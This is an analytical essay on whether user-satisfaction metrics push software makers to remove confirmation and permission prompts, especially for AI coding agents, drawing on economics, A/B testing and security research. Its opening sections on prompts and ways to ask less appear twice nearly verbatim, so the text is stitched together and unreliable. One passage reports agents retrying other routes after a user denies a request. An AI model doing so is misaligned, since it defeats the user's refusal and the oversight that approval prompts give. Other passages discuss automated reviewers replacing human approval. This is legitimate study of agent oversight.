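# Do user-satisfaction metrics remove confirmation prompts and permission requests?

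## What approval prompts are for and how companies measure satisfaction

An approval prompt is a message that pauses a program until a person says yes or no. Operating systems, phones and websites have used such prompts for decades, and AI coding agents now use them too. A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write and run software on a developer's computer. It edits files, installs packages and executes commands, and it chooses most of these steps itself. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of the 21 products they examined stop before a step and wait for permission. They note that one instruction, such as reworking a login module, can trigger dozens of prompts.

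Before a coding agent runs a command, it may show the user the command's text and ask for approval. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of permission prompts and face "dozens or hundreds" of these decisions a day. At that rate, a user who sees a hundred prompts in a day would refuse about three.

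We can't tell from that rate whether she is careful. Most commands are harmless, so a developer would approve nearly all of them whether she read every one or had stopped reading. Anthropic leans towards the view that developers stop reading, and in August 2026 it made an automated check the default way to review commands for most of its individual and team subscribers.

Users dislike interruptions, so measuring user satisfaction may lead software companies to remove confirmation prompts and permission requests. Whether it does depends on what a given prompt is for, what replaces it, and what exactly the company measures.

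### Confirmations, permissions and consent

A confirmation prompt checks whether the user really wants an action that he or she has started. Microsoft's *Confirmations*, a design guide from the Windows 7 era, defines the prompt as one that follows directly from something the user did. For example, when someone chooses to format a drive, Windows asks whether to proceed. Unless the click was a mistake, the person does want to proceed. A wrong answer usually harms the same person, who loses a file or an afternoon's work.

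With a permission request, the program or agent has initiated the action, so the user has more to work out. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, point out that a developer must judge both what a command would do and whether it fits the delegated task. The harm can also extend further. If a developer approves a command that deletes a customer database, the employer and the customers bear the loss. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who decides.

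A consent request, such as a cookie banner, asks a person to agree to a use of their data. If the person agrees, the company benefits and the person gives up some privacy.

Whether the action can be undone matters in all of these cases. A user may be able to restore a deleted file from the Recycle Bin, but can't take back a password that an agent has posted on a public site, or personal data that has passed through several advertising firms. *How to Ask For Permission* (Felt, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) proposes a decision procedure for smartphones built around this point. If the user can easily reverse an action, or if its abuse would only be annoying, the phone should allow it without asking. If the user normally starts the action or can alter it, the permission should be part of the task, so that picking two photos to share grants access to those two photos. Only the remaining permissions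 call for a dialog, or for a warning at installation if the program must later act when the user isn't present. The researchers sorted 83 permissions this way, assigning 55% to automatic approval, 23% to ordinary controls such as the photo picker, 16% to dialogs and 6% to installation warnings.

### What a prompt does besides stopping an action

The obvious way to judge an approval prompt is by its catch rate, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops. Prompts can also have other uses, some of which remain even if the user approves every request.

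An approval prompt can inform the user. Felt and colleagues give two reasons for platforms to involve users: to tell them about risks and to give them a part in the decision. A developer who approves the installation of an unfamiliar package at least knows that it is there. But a prompt informs users only if they can understand what it shows, and often they can't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a Python setup script, which looks routine even though the script can contain any code.

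A prompt also assigns responsibility. Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, has a setting called "Allow all" under which its agent never asks for approval. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains that a warning dialog appears the first time a user selects this setting. By clicking through it once, the user formally accepts the risk of every later action.

A click on an approval prompt also leaves a record. European data protection law requires a company that relies on consent to be able to show that the person gave it. A banner that nobody reads can still produce that record, so a company may have reason to keep it whether or not it protects anyone.

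Finally, prompts can push software makers to request less access to protected parts of the system. If a program triggers a dialog each time it uses those parts, its maker has a reason to rewrite it to use them less often. The prompts in Windows Vista are the standard example. This works because the prompts annoy users, but a satisfaction survey would count that annoyance purely as a drawback unless users blamed the program rather than the operating system.

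### Ways to ask less

The most direct way to reduce prompts is to delete them. Microsoft's rule of thumb for designers was to remove a confirmation if users give the same answer about 98% of the time, with possible exceptions for security, legal and safety matters. Claude Code's 97% approval rate is just below that threshold, so the security exception is almost the only reason under this rule to keep the prompt for the developer and her hundredth box. The rule was also meant for actions that users start themselves, so it fits agents poorly. The design guidelines of GNOME, a desktop environment for Linux, also call such dialogs disruptive and advise designers to consider alternatives. For agents, deletion usually takes the form of an auto-approve mode, which some products call "yolo" mode. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users switch it on because they would otherwise have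 to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In this mode, no person decides on individual actions beforehand.

An automated reviewer also takes the user out of most individual decisions, though it puts a check in the user's place. A separate model allows or blocks each proposed action; Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that it reviews actions "instead of you". Some decisions still come back to the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and Visual Studio Code passes every call that its model does not approve to the user. Microsoft warns that the feature "does not replace your judgment", but it does replace the user's judgment on the calls that the model approves. This method has spread quickly. Wang and colleagues wrote that, as of April 2026, none of their 21 products relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was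 safe. That was already out of date, since Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* had announced a preview in March.

Other methods keep a human decision but move it to a different moment, for example by saving the user's answer for later requests. In Visual Studio Code, a user may allow a command once, for the session or always, and approving a command prefix covers the same command with other arguments. A saved approval therefore covers actions that the user has mostly not seen yet. Wang and colleagues object that each such click widens what the agent may do, with no principled mechanism to narrow it again. The editor does have a command that clears all saved approvals, but users must remember to run it. Salerno and colleagues caution designers that a tool may be wrong to treat a long run of approvals as a stable preference, because the run may reflect fatigue.

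Another option is to group approvals, so that the agent presents a plan and, once the user approves it, carries out the steps without asking again. People do seem to engage more with plans, since Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of them, compared with 3% of single permission requests. However, the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch harmful plans, because developers also reject plans that are clumsy or misread the task.

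## What approval prompts are for and how companies measure satisfaction

An approval prompt pauses a program until a person says yes or no. Operating systems, phones and websites have used such prompts for years, and AI coding agents now use them too. A coding agent uses a language model to write and run software on a developer's computer. It edits files, installs packages and executes commands, and it chooses most of these steps itself. Many agents stop before a step and wait for permission. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found this in 15 of the 21 products they examined, and they note that one instruction, such as reworking a login module, can trigger dozens of prompts.

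Before a coding agent runs a command, it may show the user the command's text and ask for approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and face "dozens or hundreds" of these decisions a day. At that rate, a user who saw a hundred prompts in a day would refuse about three.

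We can't tell from that rate whether she is careful. Most commands are harmless, so a developer who reads every one would approve nearly all of them, and so would a developer who had stopped reading. Anthropic leans towards thinking that developers stop reading, and in August 2026 it made an automated check the default way to review commands for its individual and team subscribers.

Users dislike interruptions, and software companies measure what users like, so satisfaction metrics could lead companies to remove confirmation prompts and permission requests. Whether a company removes a given prompt depends on what the prompt is for, what would replace it, and exactly what the company measures.

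### Confirmations, permissions and consent

A confirmation prompt checks whether users really want an action they have started. Microsoft's *Confirmations*, a design guide from the Windows 7 era, says the defining feature is that the dialog follows directly from something the user did. For example, when someone chooses to format a drive, Windows displays a prompt before proceeding. Unless they clicked by mistake, they want to proceed. A wrong answer usually harms the same person, who loses a file or an afternoon's work.

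When a program or agent requests permission, it has initiated the action itself, so the user has more to work out. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, point out that a developer must judge both what a command would do and whether it fits the delegated task. The action can also harm people who didn't approve it, such as the employer and customers if the agent deletes a customer database. Economists call such harm to people other than the decision-maker an externality.

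A consent request, such as a cookie banner, asks a person to agree to a use of their data. A person who agrees gives up some privacy for the company's benefit.

Whether an action can be undone matters for every kind of prompt. A deleted file may still be in the Recycle Bin, but nobody can recall a password that an agent has posted on a public site, or personal data that has passed through several advertising firms. *How to Ask For Permission* (Felt, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) proposes a decision procedure for smartphones based on this distinction. The phone should allow an action without asking if the user can easily reverse it or if its abuse would only be annoying. If the user normally starts the action or can alter it, permission should be part of the task itself, so that picking two photos to share grants access to those two photos. The remaining actions need a dialog, or a warning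 at installation if the program must later act when the user isn't present. The researchers sorted 83 permissions this way, assigning 55% to automatic approval, 23% to ordinary controls such as the photo picker, 16% to dialogs and 6% to installation warnings.

### What a prompt does besides stopping an action

The obvious way to judge an approval prompt is by its catch rate, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops. But a prompt can also have other uses, some of which remain even if the user approves every request.

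An approval prompt can inform the user. Felt and colleagues give two reasons for platforms to involve users: to tell them about risks and to give them a part in the decision. A developer who approves installing an unfamiliar package at least knows it is there. But a prompt informs users only if they can understand what it shows, and often they can't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a Python setup script, which looks routine even though the script can contain any code.

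A prompt also assigns responsibility. Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, has an "Allow all" setting that lets its agent run every tool without confirmation. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, a warning dialog appears the first time a user selects it. A user who clicks through the warning has nominally accepted the risk of every later action.

Clicking on a prompt also creates a record. European data protection law requires a company that relies on consent to be able to show that the person gave it. A consent banner that nobody reads can still produce records for this purpose, so a company may have reason to keep it even if it protects no one.

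Prompts can also lead software makers to change their programs. If a program triggers a dialog each time it accesses protected parts of the system, the dialogs annoy users, which gives its maker a reason to rewrite it to need that access less often. The prompts in Windows Vista are the standard example. Unless users blame the program for the annoyance, a satisfaction survey of the operating system would count it only as a negative, even though it motivates the rewrite.

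### Ways to ask less

The most direct way is to delete the prompt. Microsoft's rule of thumb for its designers was to remove a confirmation if users give the same answer about 98% of the time, with possible exceptions for security, legal and safety matters. Claude Code's 97% approval rate is just below that threshold, so a designer who applied the rule to agents would have to justify asking almost entirely on security grounds. The design guidelines for GNOME, a Linux desktop environment, also describe such dialogs as disruptive and advise designers to consider alternatives. Agent products usually remove prompts through an auto-approve mode, which some call "yolo" mode. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users switch it on because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In this mode, nobody approves individual actions beforehand.

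An automated reviewer also takes the user out of most individual decisions, but it puts another check in the user's place. A separate model reviews a proposed action "instead of you", as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* puts it, and allows or blocks it. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, while Visual Studio Code passes every call that the model does not approve to the user. Microsoft warns that its feature "does not replace your judgment", but it does replace the user's judgment on the calls that the model approves. The method has spread quickly. Wang and colleagues maintained that no product in their survey, which ran to April 2026, relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe, but Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* had already announced a preview of one that did in March.

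Other methods keep the human decision but change when it is made. For example, a product can remember the user's answer. Visual Studio Code lets a user allow a command once, for the session or always, and approving a command prefix covers the same command with other arguments. A saved approval therefore applies to a class of actions that the user has mostly not seen yet. Wang and colleagues object that each such click widens what the agent may do, with no principled mechanism to narrow it again, although the editor does have a command that users can run to clear all saved approvals. Salerno and colleagues caution designers that a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue, in which case a tool would be wrong to treat it as a stable preference.

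A product can also group several actions into one plan for the user to approve, then carry out the steps with fewer questions or none. People seem to engage more with plans, since Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of them, compared with 3% of single permission requests. The 39% doesn't measure how often users catch harmful plans, because developers also reject plans that are merely clumsy or that misread the task.

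Undo lets users decide after an action whether to keep its result. Microsoft prefers it to routine confirmations, provided users can notice their mistakes. A sandbox limits which files and networks a program can reach, so someone makes the decision in advance by setting those limits. The agent then acts freely within them and may have to ask before going beyond them. Wang and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that sandboxing cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. A sandbox protects only against the actions it covers, and the one in Visual Studio Code restricts terminal commands but does not cover every tool.

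Counting prompts can also mislead because a drop in prompts may mean that the agent is allowed to do less. For example, Claude Code has a mode for unattended scripts that denies any action that would normally trigger a prompt.

### What companies measure

In this report, a satisfaction metric is any measure of how much users like a product or whether they keep using it. The simplest is a survey. For example, Claude Code sometimes asks "How is Claude doing this session?", and Anthropic records the rating. Star ratings in an app store are similar but public. Complaint volume is the number of support requests and angry posts, so it reflects only users who feel strongly enough to write. Retention is the share of users who still use the product after a month or a year.

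Companies also collect usage data, which they can do without asking users anything. Anthropic shows its business customers how many lines of code their developers commit with Claude Code and how many pull requests (bundles of proposed code changes) they merge. In *Measuring the User Experience on a Large Scale*, Rodden and Fu (2010) described a Google framework called HEART, which combines usage data with what users report to guide product decisions. HEART stands for happiness, engagement, adoption, retention and task success (Interaction Design Foundation, *Google's HEART Framework for Measuring UX*). Happiness and engagement can diverge, for example when a developer resents a tool but uses it daily because her employer bought it.

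To learn whether a particular change moves such a metric, companies run A/B tests. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, describe the method. The company assigns users at random to version A, the existing product, or version B, the product with one change, and each user keeps the same version on every visit. The effect of the change is the difference between the group averages:

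effect of B = (average of the metric in group B) − (average of the metric in group A)

Suppose version B drops a prompt, and users in group B return an average of 4.1 times a week, compared with 4.0 in group A. The difference is 0.1 visits a week, or 2.5%. If that gap is larger than chance would plausibly produce, the company can attribute it to the missing prompt, because the groups have no other systematic difference.

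A test usually yields many metrics, some of which improve while others get worse, so Kohavi and Longbotham want companies to choose in advance one overall criterion that weighs them. It should be measurable within a short period, such as two weeks, and still predict long-term success, which they call the hard part. When a search engine gets worse, the number of searches rises at first because people have to try again, so a company that used this number as its criterion would mistake the decline for an improvement. The criterion can also include limits. At Microsoft's search engine Bing, the team behind a new advertising format had to raise revenue without degrading the main measures of user engagement. The method also allows a company to set a similar limit on harmful actions, if it can count them.

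Random assignment is important for testing claims about prompts. Kohavi and Longbotham report that users of Microsoft's Office 365 who see more error messages are less likely to cancel, because heavy users see more errors and are also less likely to cancel. Anthropic says that business users of its automated reviewer ship about 25% more pull requests, but it mentions no random assignment for that figure, so heavier use could also explain the difference. Even the intuitive idea that fewer prompts make users happier needs a test, since only about a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested on its experimentation platform improved the metric they were supposed to improve.

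### The question

The question is whether satisfaction metrics reliably select against per-action approval, which requires a person to approve a specific action before the system carries it out. This would happen if versions with fewer prompts scored better and the company kept whatever scored better, even if nobody there wanted less oversight.

Satisfaction metrics "reliably" remove prompts only if the pattern holds for years and across products with different makers and different stakes. Some company has surely removed a prompt because of a bad survey score, but a single case would prove little. If a company restores a prompt it had removed, or adds one despite complaints, that counts against the claim.

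The removal of a prompt counts as evidence only if the satisfaction metric also caused it. Felt and colleagues, academics who were not selling phones, arrived at a design under which the twenty popular iPhone apps they checked would show an average of 0.25 dialogs each. They wanted few dialogs because people who see the same one too often stop reading it, an effect known as habituation. A company that took their advice would remove prompts for safety, and its ratings might rise as a by-product. Anthropic gives both fewer interruptions and fewer dangerous commands as reasons for changing its default, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much each reason mattered.

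Whether users dislike prompts, whether prompts work, and who can remove them are separate questions. Cookie banners irritate people, but they persist because website owners cannot lawfully drop the request and keep tracking visitors. In Visual Studio Code, an organisation can disable the "Allow all" setting for its staff, so developers who dislike the prompts cannot use it to remove them unless their employer agrees.

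## Why a satisfaction metric might favour removing prompts, in theory

The argument that satisfaction metrics remove prompts has three premises:

1. Every prompt costs users time, and the annoyance affects a satisfaction metric almost at once.
2. A prompt's benefit is a harm that did not happen. Such harms are rare, may come to light months later and often fall on someone other than the user, so preventing one hardly changes the metric.
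3. A team that earns its rewards through the metric will do what raises it.

If all of this is true, the team will cut prompts, including some that prevent enough harm to justify the interruption. Prompts clearly take time, but the claims about benefits and rewards are less obvious. Economists and security researchers have studied both.

### Rewarding one task among several

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone when it can measure only some parts of their job. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

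In their model a worker divides effort between tasks, and the employer pays

wage = α × (measured result) + β

where β is a fixed salary and α is the reward for each unit of the measured result. An hour of work is equally tiring whichever task it goes to, and the worker will put in some hours without any bonus. One version concerns a contractor who remodels a home. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and the job is worth nothing to her if he puts no effort into those.

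If α is zero, the contractor gains nothing by favouring either task, so he will split his hours as the homeowner asks. With any α above zero, he earns more for each hour he moves from care to speed, without working any harder, so he moves them all. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage is best here, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk.

For a product team, user satisfaction is like finishing on time, and preventing rare harms is like attention to detail. The comparison probably understates the problem, because the contractor only neglects the details, whereas a team that deletes a useful prompt raises its score by making the unmeasured result worse. However, the contractor's two tasks compete for the same hours, while the team's two goals don't always compete. In the model, the employer has more reason to reward the measured task if work on it makes the other task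 easier. For example, a team that rewrites a confusing dialog might make it both quicker to answer and more likely to catch a mistake.

In the model, a company can remedy the problem by paying the team a fixed salary, giving the hard-to-measure work to different people, or restricting what the team may do. For example, it could let the product team change anything except permission dialogs and put a security team in charge of those. So the theory doesn't imply that every company with a satisfaction survey will remove its prompts, since a company that understands the problem has reason to avoid it.

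FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in a glossary of open scholarship, quotes Strathern's 1997 wording of the law named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". People tend to like tools that work, so a satisfaction score is normally some evidence of how well a product works. Once a team has to raise the score, it will look for quick ways to do so. Deleting a dialog may take an afternoon, while making an agent less prone to errors may take a year. The score can still accurately record how users feel, but it becomes a worse guide to whether the product serves them.

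### Why users reject protection

Users may also be right to want fewer prompts. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who ignore security advice are usually making a sensible economic choice. If a harm H strikes some fraction of users each year, and a piece of advice lowers that fraction by Δp, then following the advice pays only if

cost of following it < Δp × H

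Herley argues that security experts accept any advice with some benefit because they treat users' time as having no value. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours cleaning up, the average loss is six minutes per user per year. Advice that prevented every such attack would therefore save time only if following it took each user less than 0.98 seconds a day.

Herley applies the same reasoning to phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. He estimates that 0.37% of users fall victim each year. If each victim spends 10 hours cleaning up, the average loss is 2.22 minutes per user a year. A user who checks web addresses for a minute a day spends 365 minutes a year, which is 164 times what the checking could save even if it worked perfectly. Herley values the time of 180 million American adults online at twice the minimum wage, so the checking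 would cost 15.9 billion dollars a year to avoid clean-up work worth 96 million.

One of his examples is the warning a browser shows when it can't verify a website's certificate, the file that proves the site's identity. Herley found no evidence that this warning had ever saved a user from harm. Phishing sites hardly ever used certificates, so they rarely triggered the warning, and almost all the sites that did trigger it were legitimate ones with an expired or mismatched certificate. He concluded that, to a good approximation, 100% of certificate errors were false positives.

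The warnings may still have been useful. Herley says that attackers went without certificates because they did not want to risk triggering the warning. If so, the warning deterred one kind of attack, and that benefit wouldn't appear in any count of users saved. He also accepts that browsers can't do without certificates, that most security advice has some benefit, and that data on how often attacks succeed are scarce.

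Herley was writing about users who ignore advice, so applying his argument to companies requires a further inference. If a protection isn't worth its users' time, a company that follows their satisfaction will remove it, and may be right to. But satisfaction is a less reliable guide when the user bears only part of the loss. Herley notes that American banks refunded most victims of online fraud, so a customer who avoided phishing was mainly saving the bank's money. Likewise, a developer who reads every command may mainly be protecting her employer. Reading may not help much anyway, since *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* identified uninformative prompts as a problem in 31 of 290 incident reports.

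### What one prompt is worth

Herley's test becomes a formula for a single prompt:

value of a prompt = p × d × L − c

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, d is the catch rate, L is the loss if the harmful action goes ahead, and c is the loss from asking. The prompt is worth showing if the result is above zero, that is, if L exceeds c / (p × d).

In this illustrative example, a prompt takes a developer 5 seconds and her time costs $60 an hour, so c is $0.083. One action in 10,000 is harmful. The two lower catch rates in the table come from an Anthropic experiment in which paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands overall and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

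| Catch rate (d) | Prompts answered per harmful action caught | Time spent answering them | Loss above which the prompt pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 14 hours | about $830 |
| 13.6% | about 73,500 | 102 hours | about $6,100 |
| 5% | 200,000 | 278 hours | about $16,700 |

At a catch rate of 13.6%, a prompt may be well worth five seconds when it protects a customer database, but it wastes time when it protects a scratch file. More careful reading doesn't necessarily lower the threshold. If the developer spent 30 seconds on each prompt and caught 80% of harmful actions, prompting would be worthwhile only when a harmful action would cause more than 6,250 dollars in damage, because each prompt would take six times as long.

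The formula also shows how a user's interests can differ from everyone else's. Suppose a harmful action would cost 20,000 dollars, of which the developer using the product would bear 1,000 and her employer and its customers the rest. With a catch rate of 13.6%, each prompt has a net benefit of 19 cents overall but a net cost of 7 cents to the developer. It would be reasonable for her to rate the product higher without the prompt, but a company that followed her rating would remove a prompt that is worth keeping overall.

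The catch rate should count only harmful actions that stay blocked. Salerno and colleagues point out that agents are designed to try other routes after a user denies a request. If the agent deletes the same files with a different command, the refusal has not prevented the harm. The formula also leaves out a prompt's other uses, such as keeping a record or deterring software makers from asking for too much access.

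*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a similar model that compares the cost of reviewing an action with the expected harm from leaving it unreviewed. In its simplest form, a company should review every action if the expected harm exceeds the cost of review, and none if it is lower. That rule assumes review always works, but at a catch rate of 13.6%, the expected harm would have to be more than seven times the cost of review to justify it.

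In the fuller version of the model, errors can build on earlier errors, so each unreviewed action becomes more dangerous as the agent takes more of them. The best policy may then be to review only some actions. In one of the book's examples, the expected harm per action is a third of the cost of review, and the company does best to review about a fifth of actions. The book presents the model as conceptual, not as an estimate from data. If the model is roughly right, removing the last few prompts does more damage than removing the first few but saves the same amount of time per prompt.

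### What an approval rate leaves out

A company that can't observe p, d or L may be tempted to judge a prompt by how often users say yes. If f is the share of harmless requests that users refuse, then

approval rate = 1 − p × d − (1 − p) × f

If p is still 1 in 10,000 and f is 3%, users who catch no harmful actions will approve 97.00% of requests, and users who catch every one will approve 96.99%. The approval rate therefore barely reflects whether users catch harmful actions. The loss L isn't in the equation, so the rate is also the same whether the prompt protects a scratch file or a database.

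Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an approval rate of 93%, and the company later reported 97%. On the numbers above, that rise of four percentage points is 400 times the difference in approval rate between perfect and useless review, so it must mostly reflect a change in how users treat harmless requests or in the kinds of request they see.

Approval rates are more useful for confirmations than for an agent's permission requests, because a person who cancels an action they started has usually noticed a slip. At Microsoft's 98% threshold for removal, a confirmation would catch one slip in every 50 dialogs. At 5 seconds each, those 50 dialogs take a little over four minutes. Removing them makes sense if the typical slip takes less time than that to repair. The same calculation doesn't work for an agent's requests, since a user may refuse one merely because the command is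 clumsy.

### Why an experiment shows the gain before the harm

An A/B test could in principle measure the harm from removing a prompt as well as the gain in satisfaction. It would need far more data to do so. Suppose a company wants to compare two rates, r₁ and r₂. It accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (5% significance), and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size (80% power). The standard approximation for the number of sessions needed in each group is

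n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal distribution that correspond to the chosen significance and power.

If removing the prompt raises the share of satisfied sessions from 60% to 61%, the company needs about 37,500 sessions in each group to detect the gain. Suppose each session contains one prompt like the one in the earlier example. Without the prompt, 1 in 10,000 sessions ends in harm. With it, at a catch rate of 13.6%, the rate falls to 0.864 in 10,000. To detect that difference, the company needs about 7.9 million sessions in each group, or about 61 million if the catch rate is 5%.

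With 10,000 sessions a day in each group, the company would have the satisfaction result in four days and the harm result after more than two years. If it stopped at 37,500 sessions, it would expect 3.75 harmful sessions without the prompt and 3.24 with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Detecting the harm would probably take even more sessions than the formula gives, because the formula treats sessions as independent, although one user contributes many, and assumes that the company learns of every harm before the experiment ends.

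### Objections

Users may value safety enough for the metric to reflect it, since someone who loses a database to an agent may well cancel. Other customers will hear about it too, and Herley quotes PayPal's security chief as saying that phishing was "indirectly damaging our brand". The risk to reputation gives companies a reason to keep effective prompts, but an A/B test is a poor way to detect it. Users in both groups read the same news, so a scandal lowers both averages and doesn't show up in the difference between them. Managers would have to consider the risk separately.

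Users can also value control without valuing prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users both enabled automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often than others did. A metric that favoured removing prompts for these users might leave them with a form of oversight they prefer.

A company could instead set a limit on harm, as Bing did on lost engagement, and block any release that exceeds it. Such limits are known as guardrail metrics, but many don't block every release that exceeds them. *AgentX* (2026) describes automated A/B testing for industrial recommender systems, in which only severe deterioration triggers an outright block and people review moderate warnings. Its guardrails combine several business objectives into one score. A harm that occurs in one session in 10,000 would barely change such a score unless the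 company weighted it very heavily.

Whether a company removes a prompt can also depend on its burden of proof. It might block a release only if the data show that harm has risen, or approve one only if the data show that harm has not risen by more than a set margin. An experiment of ordinary size can show neither for rare harms, so the company would remove the prompt only under the first rule.

Simulations in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) show the difference even when an experiment is large enough for its guardrail. When a metric had worsened by the full margin, a test for deterioration detected it about 73% of the time in experiments planned for 80% power. Under the strict rule, the change passed less than 5% of the time. The argument would mostly not apply to a company that used the strict rule for harm, although that company would also hold back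 harmless improvements until it had enough data.

A company doesn't have to wait for real harm either, because it can plant fake dangerous requests and count how many users approve them. Anthropic needed only 1,053 testers to estimate a catch rate this way. This weakens the claim that a prompt's benefit can't be measured, since a company can estimate much of it. But the company has to set out to do so, whereas complaints about prompts arrive without anyone looking for them.

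The objection that seems hardest to answer is that many prompts are worthless, so removing them is no loss. Some theorists think software tends to prompt users too often. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* argues that each false alarm or unnecessary prompt uses up attention that users need for other warnings, and that those who add prompts have incentives to overuse that attention. Herley compares the advice-givers to villagers who overgraze a common pasture. A satisfaction metric could correct this by making someone consider how much attention prompts use up.

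There are also reasons to prompt users less often that are unrelated to satisfaction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve each step as agents carry out longer chains of actions. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

But a satisfaction metric rewards the team for removing c, whatever the values of p, d and L, so it gives the team no reason to keep useful prompts while removing worthless ones. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated different approval policies, assuming that each prompt makes a user more likely to approve the next. It concluded that having fewer prompts helps only if the ones that matter are kept. The result depends on assumed levels of fatigue, so it illustrates the point but doesn't measure the size of the effect in practice.

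Whether a prompt is worth showing can depend on how many others the user sees. With the other numbers from the example unchanged, a prompt that guards against a 10,000-dollar loss has a net cost of about 3 cents at a catch rate of 5% and a net benefit of about 5 cents at 13.6%. If the catch rate is low because the user has already clicked through fifty trivial requests, the company should delete the trivial requests and keep this one.

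### Four conditions

The objections narrow the argument considerably. A satisfaction metric should reliably remove a prompt only if four conditions hold:

1. Whoever follows the metric controls the prompt.
2. The metric registers the cost of the prompt.
3. The metric misses the benefit.
4. No law, liability, buyer or source of revenue keeps the prompt in place.

A team can't remove prompts that another team controls, however much its users complain. If a security department controls the prompts and is responsible for incidents but not for satisfaction, the same reasoning about incentives predicts too many prompts. The metric may also fail to capture the burden of interruptions. An employer that buys a coding agent may rate it highly while its developers, whom nobody surveys, put up with the interruptions.

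Whether a satisfaction metric misses a prompt's benefit depends on the harm the prompt prevents. If a confirmation halves the share of sessions in which users delete something by mistake, from 1% to 0.5%, the formula above shows that an A/B test needs only about 4,700 sessions per group to detect the change. Users who lost their work will also say so in surveys. Satisfaction metrics should therefore tend to protect prompts that prevent common mistakes with immediate consequences for the user. They are most likely to miss the benefit of prompts that prevent rare losses to other people.

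*Where Do Security Policies Come From?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2010) offers some support for the conditions about control and outside pressure. It compared the password rules of 75 websites. Strict rules annoy users in much the same way as prompts do. The study found no link between the strictness of a site's rules and its size, the value of what it protected or how often attackers targeted it. Sites had weaker rules if they carried advertising, bought sponsored links or served users who could go elsewhere. Florêncio and Herley concluded that the strictest sites were simply "better insulated from the consequences of poor usability".

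This is a correlation in a small sample, and it concerns competition for users, not satisfaction metrics. *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale*, a larger study, found that top-ranked sites had stronger rules than lower-ranked ones, which is some evidence against the idea that popular sites relax security to please users. It also found that 12% of sites accepted single-character passwords, many because of the default settings of the software they were built on, not because anyone had decided to allow them.

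The four conditions are a hypothesis that would be easy to defend against any contrary evidence, because almost every prompt that survives has some law, customer or revenue stream that one could credit afterwards. A fair test has to first establish who controlled the prompt, what the company measured and what outside pressure existed, and then check whether the prompt survived. If companies routinely keep prompts when all four conditions hold, the hypothesis is wrong. If they remove prompts just as readily when one condition fails, something other than the satisfaction metric is probably responsible.

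## What users say they want and what their ratings reward

Prompts can only lower a satisfaction metric if users mind being asked, and most people mind cookie banners. *Four Out of Five Germans Are Annoyed by Cookie Banners* (2025) reports a YouGov survey for eco, an internet industry association, in which 82% of Germans were tired of the banners and 14% were not annoyed. About 41% used add-ons such as ad blockers to get around cookies. Eco wants simpler consent rules, so it had a reason to publicise the result, but the margin is large.

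We can't tell from this annoyance what people want instead of the banners. Someone who is tired of banners may be happy for websites to track her without asking, or she may want them to stop tracking her, or to let her answer once for every site. A company that removed its banner and kept tracking would please only the people who don't mind tracking, even though the others would have reported the same annoyance.

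People's views of the banners are also more mixed than the 82% suggests. Debating Europe, in partnership with Google, surveyed 2,000 people aged 18 to 60 online in five EU countries for *Cookies, affordability, and online choice in Europe* (2026). Many found the banners frustrating, but nearly half recognised what Friends of Europe calls "their role in keeping content free".

Clicks on consent banners are also an unclear guide to what users want. According to IAB Europe's *Ad Funding Online Services Report 2025* (2025), a study for the advertising industry, 54% of EU consumers accept all general consent banners, but some of them may only want to reach the page. TechCentral.ie's *European member states and Google still want to keep cookie banners* reports that 3–10% of internet users want tracking and that tricks such as hidden reject buttons push consent rates up to 90%, but it gives no source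 for these figures.

### How much say people want over AI agents

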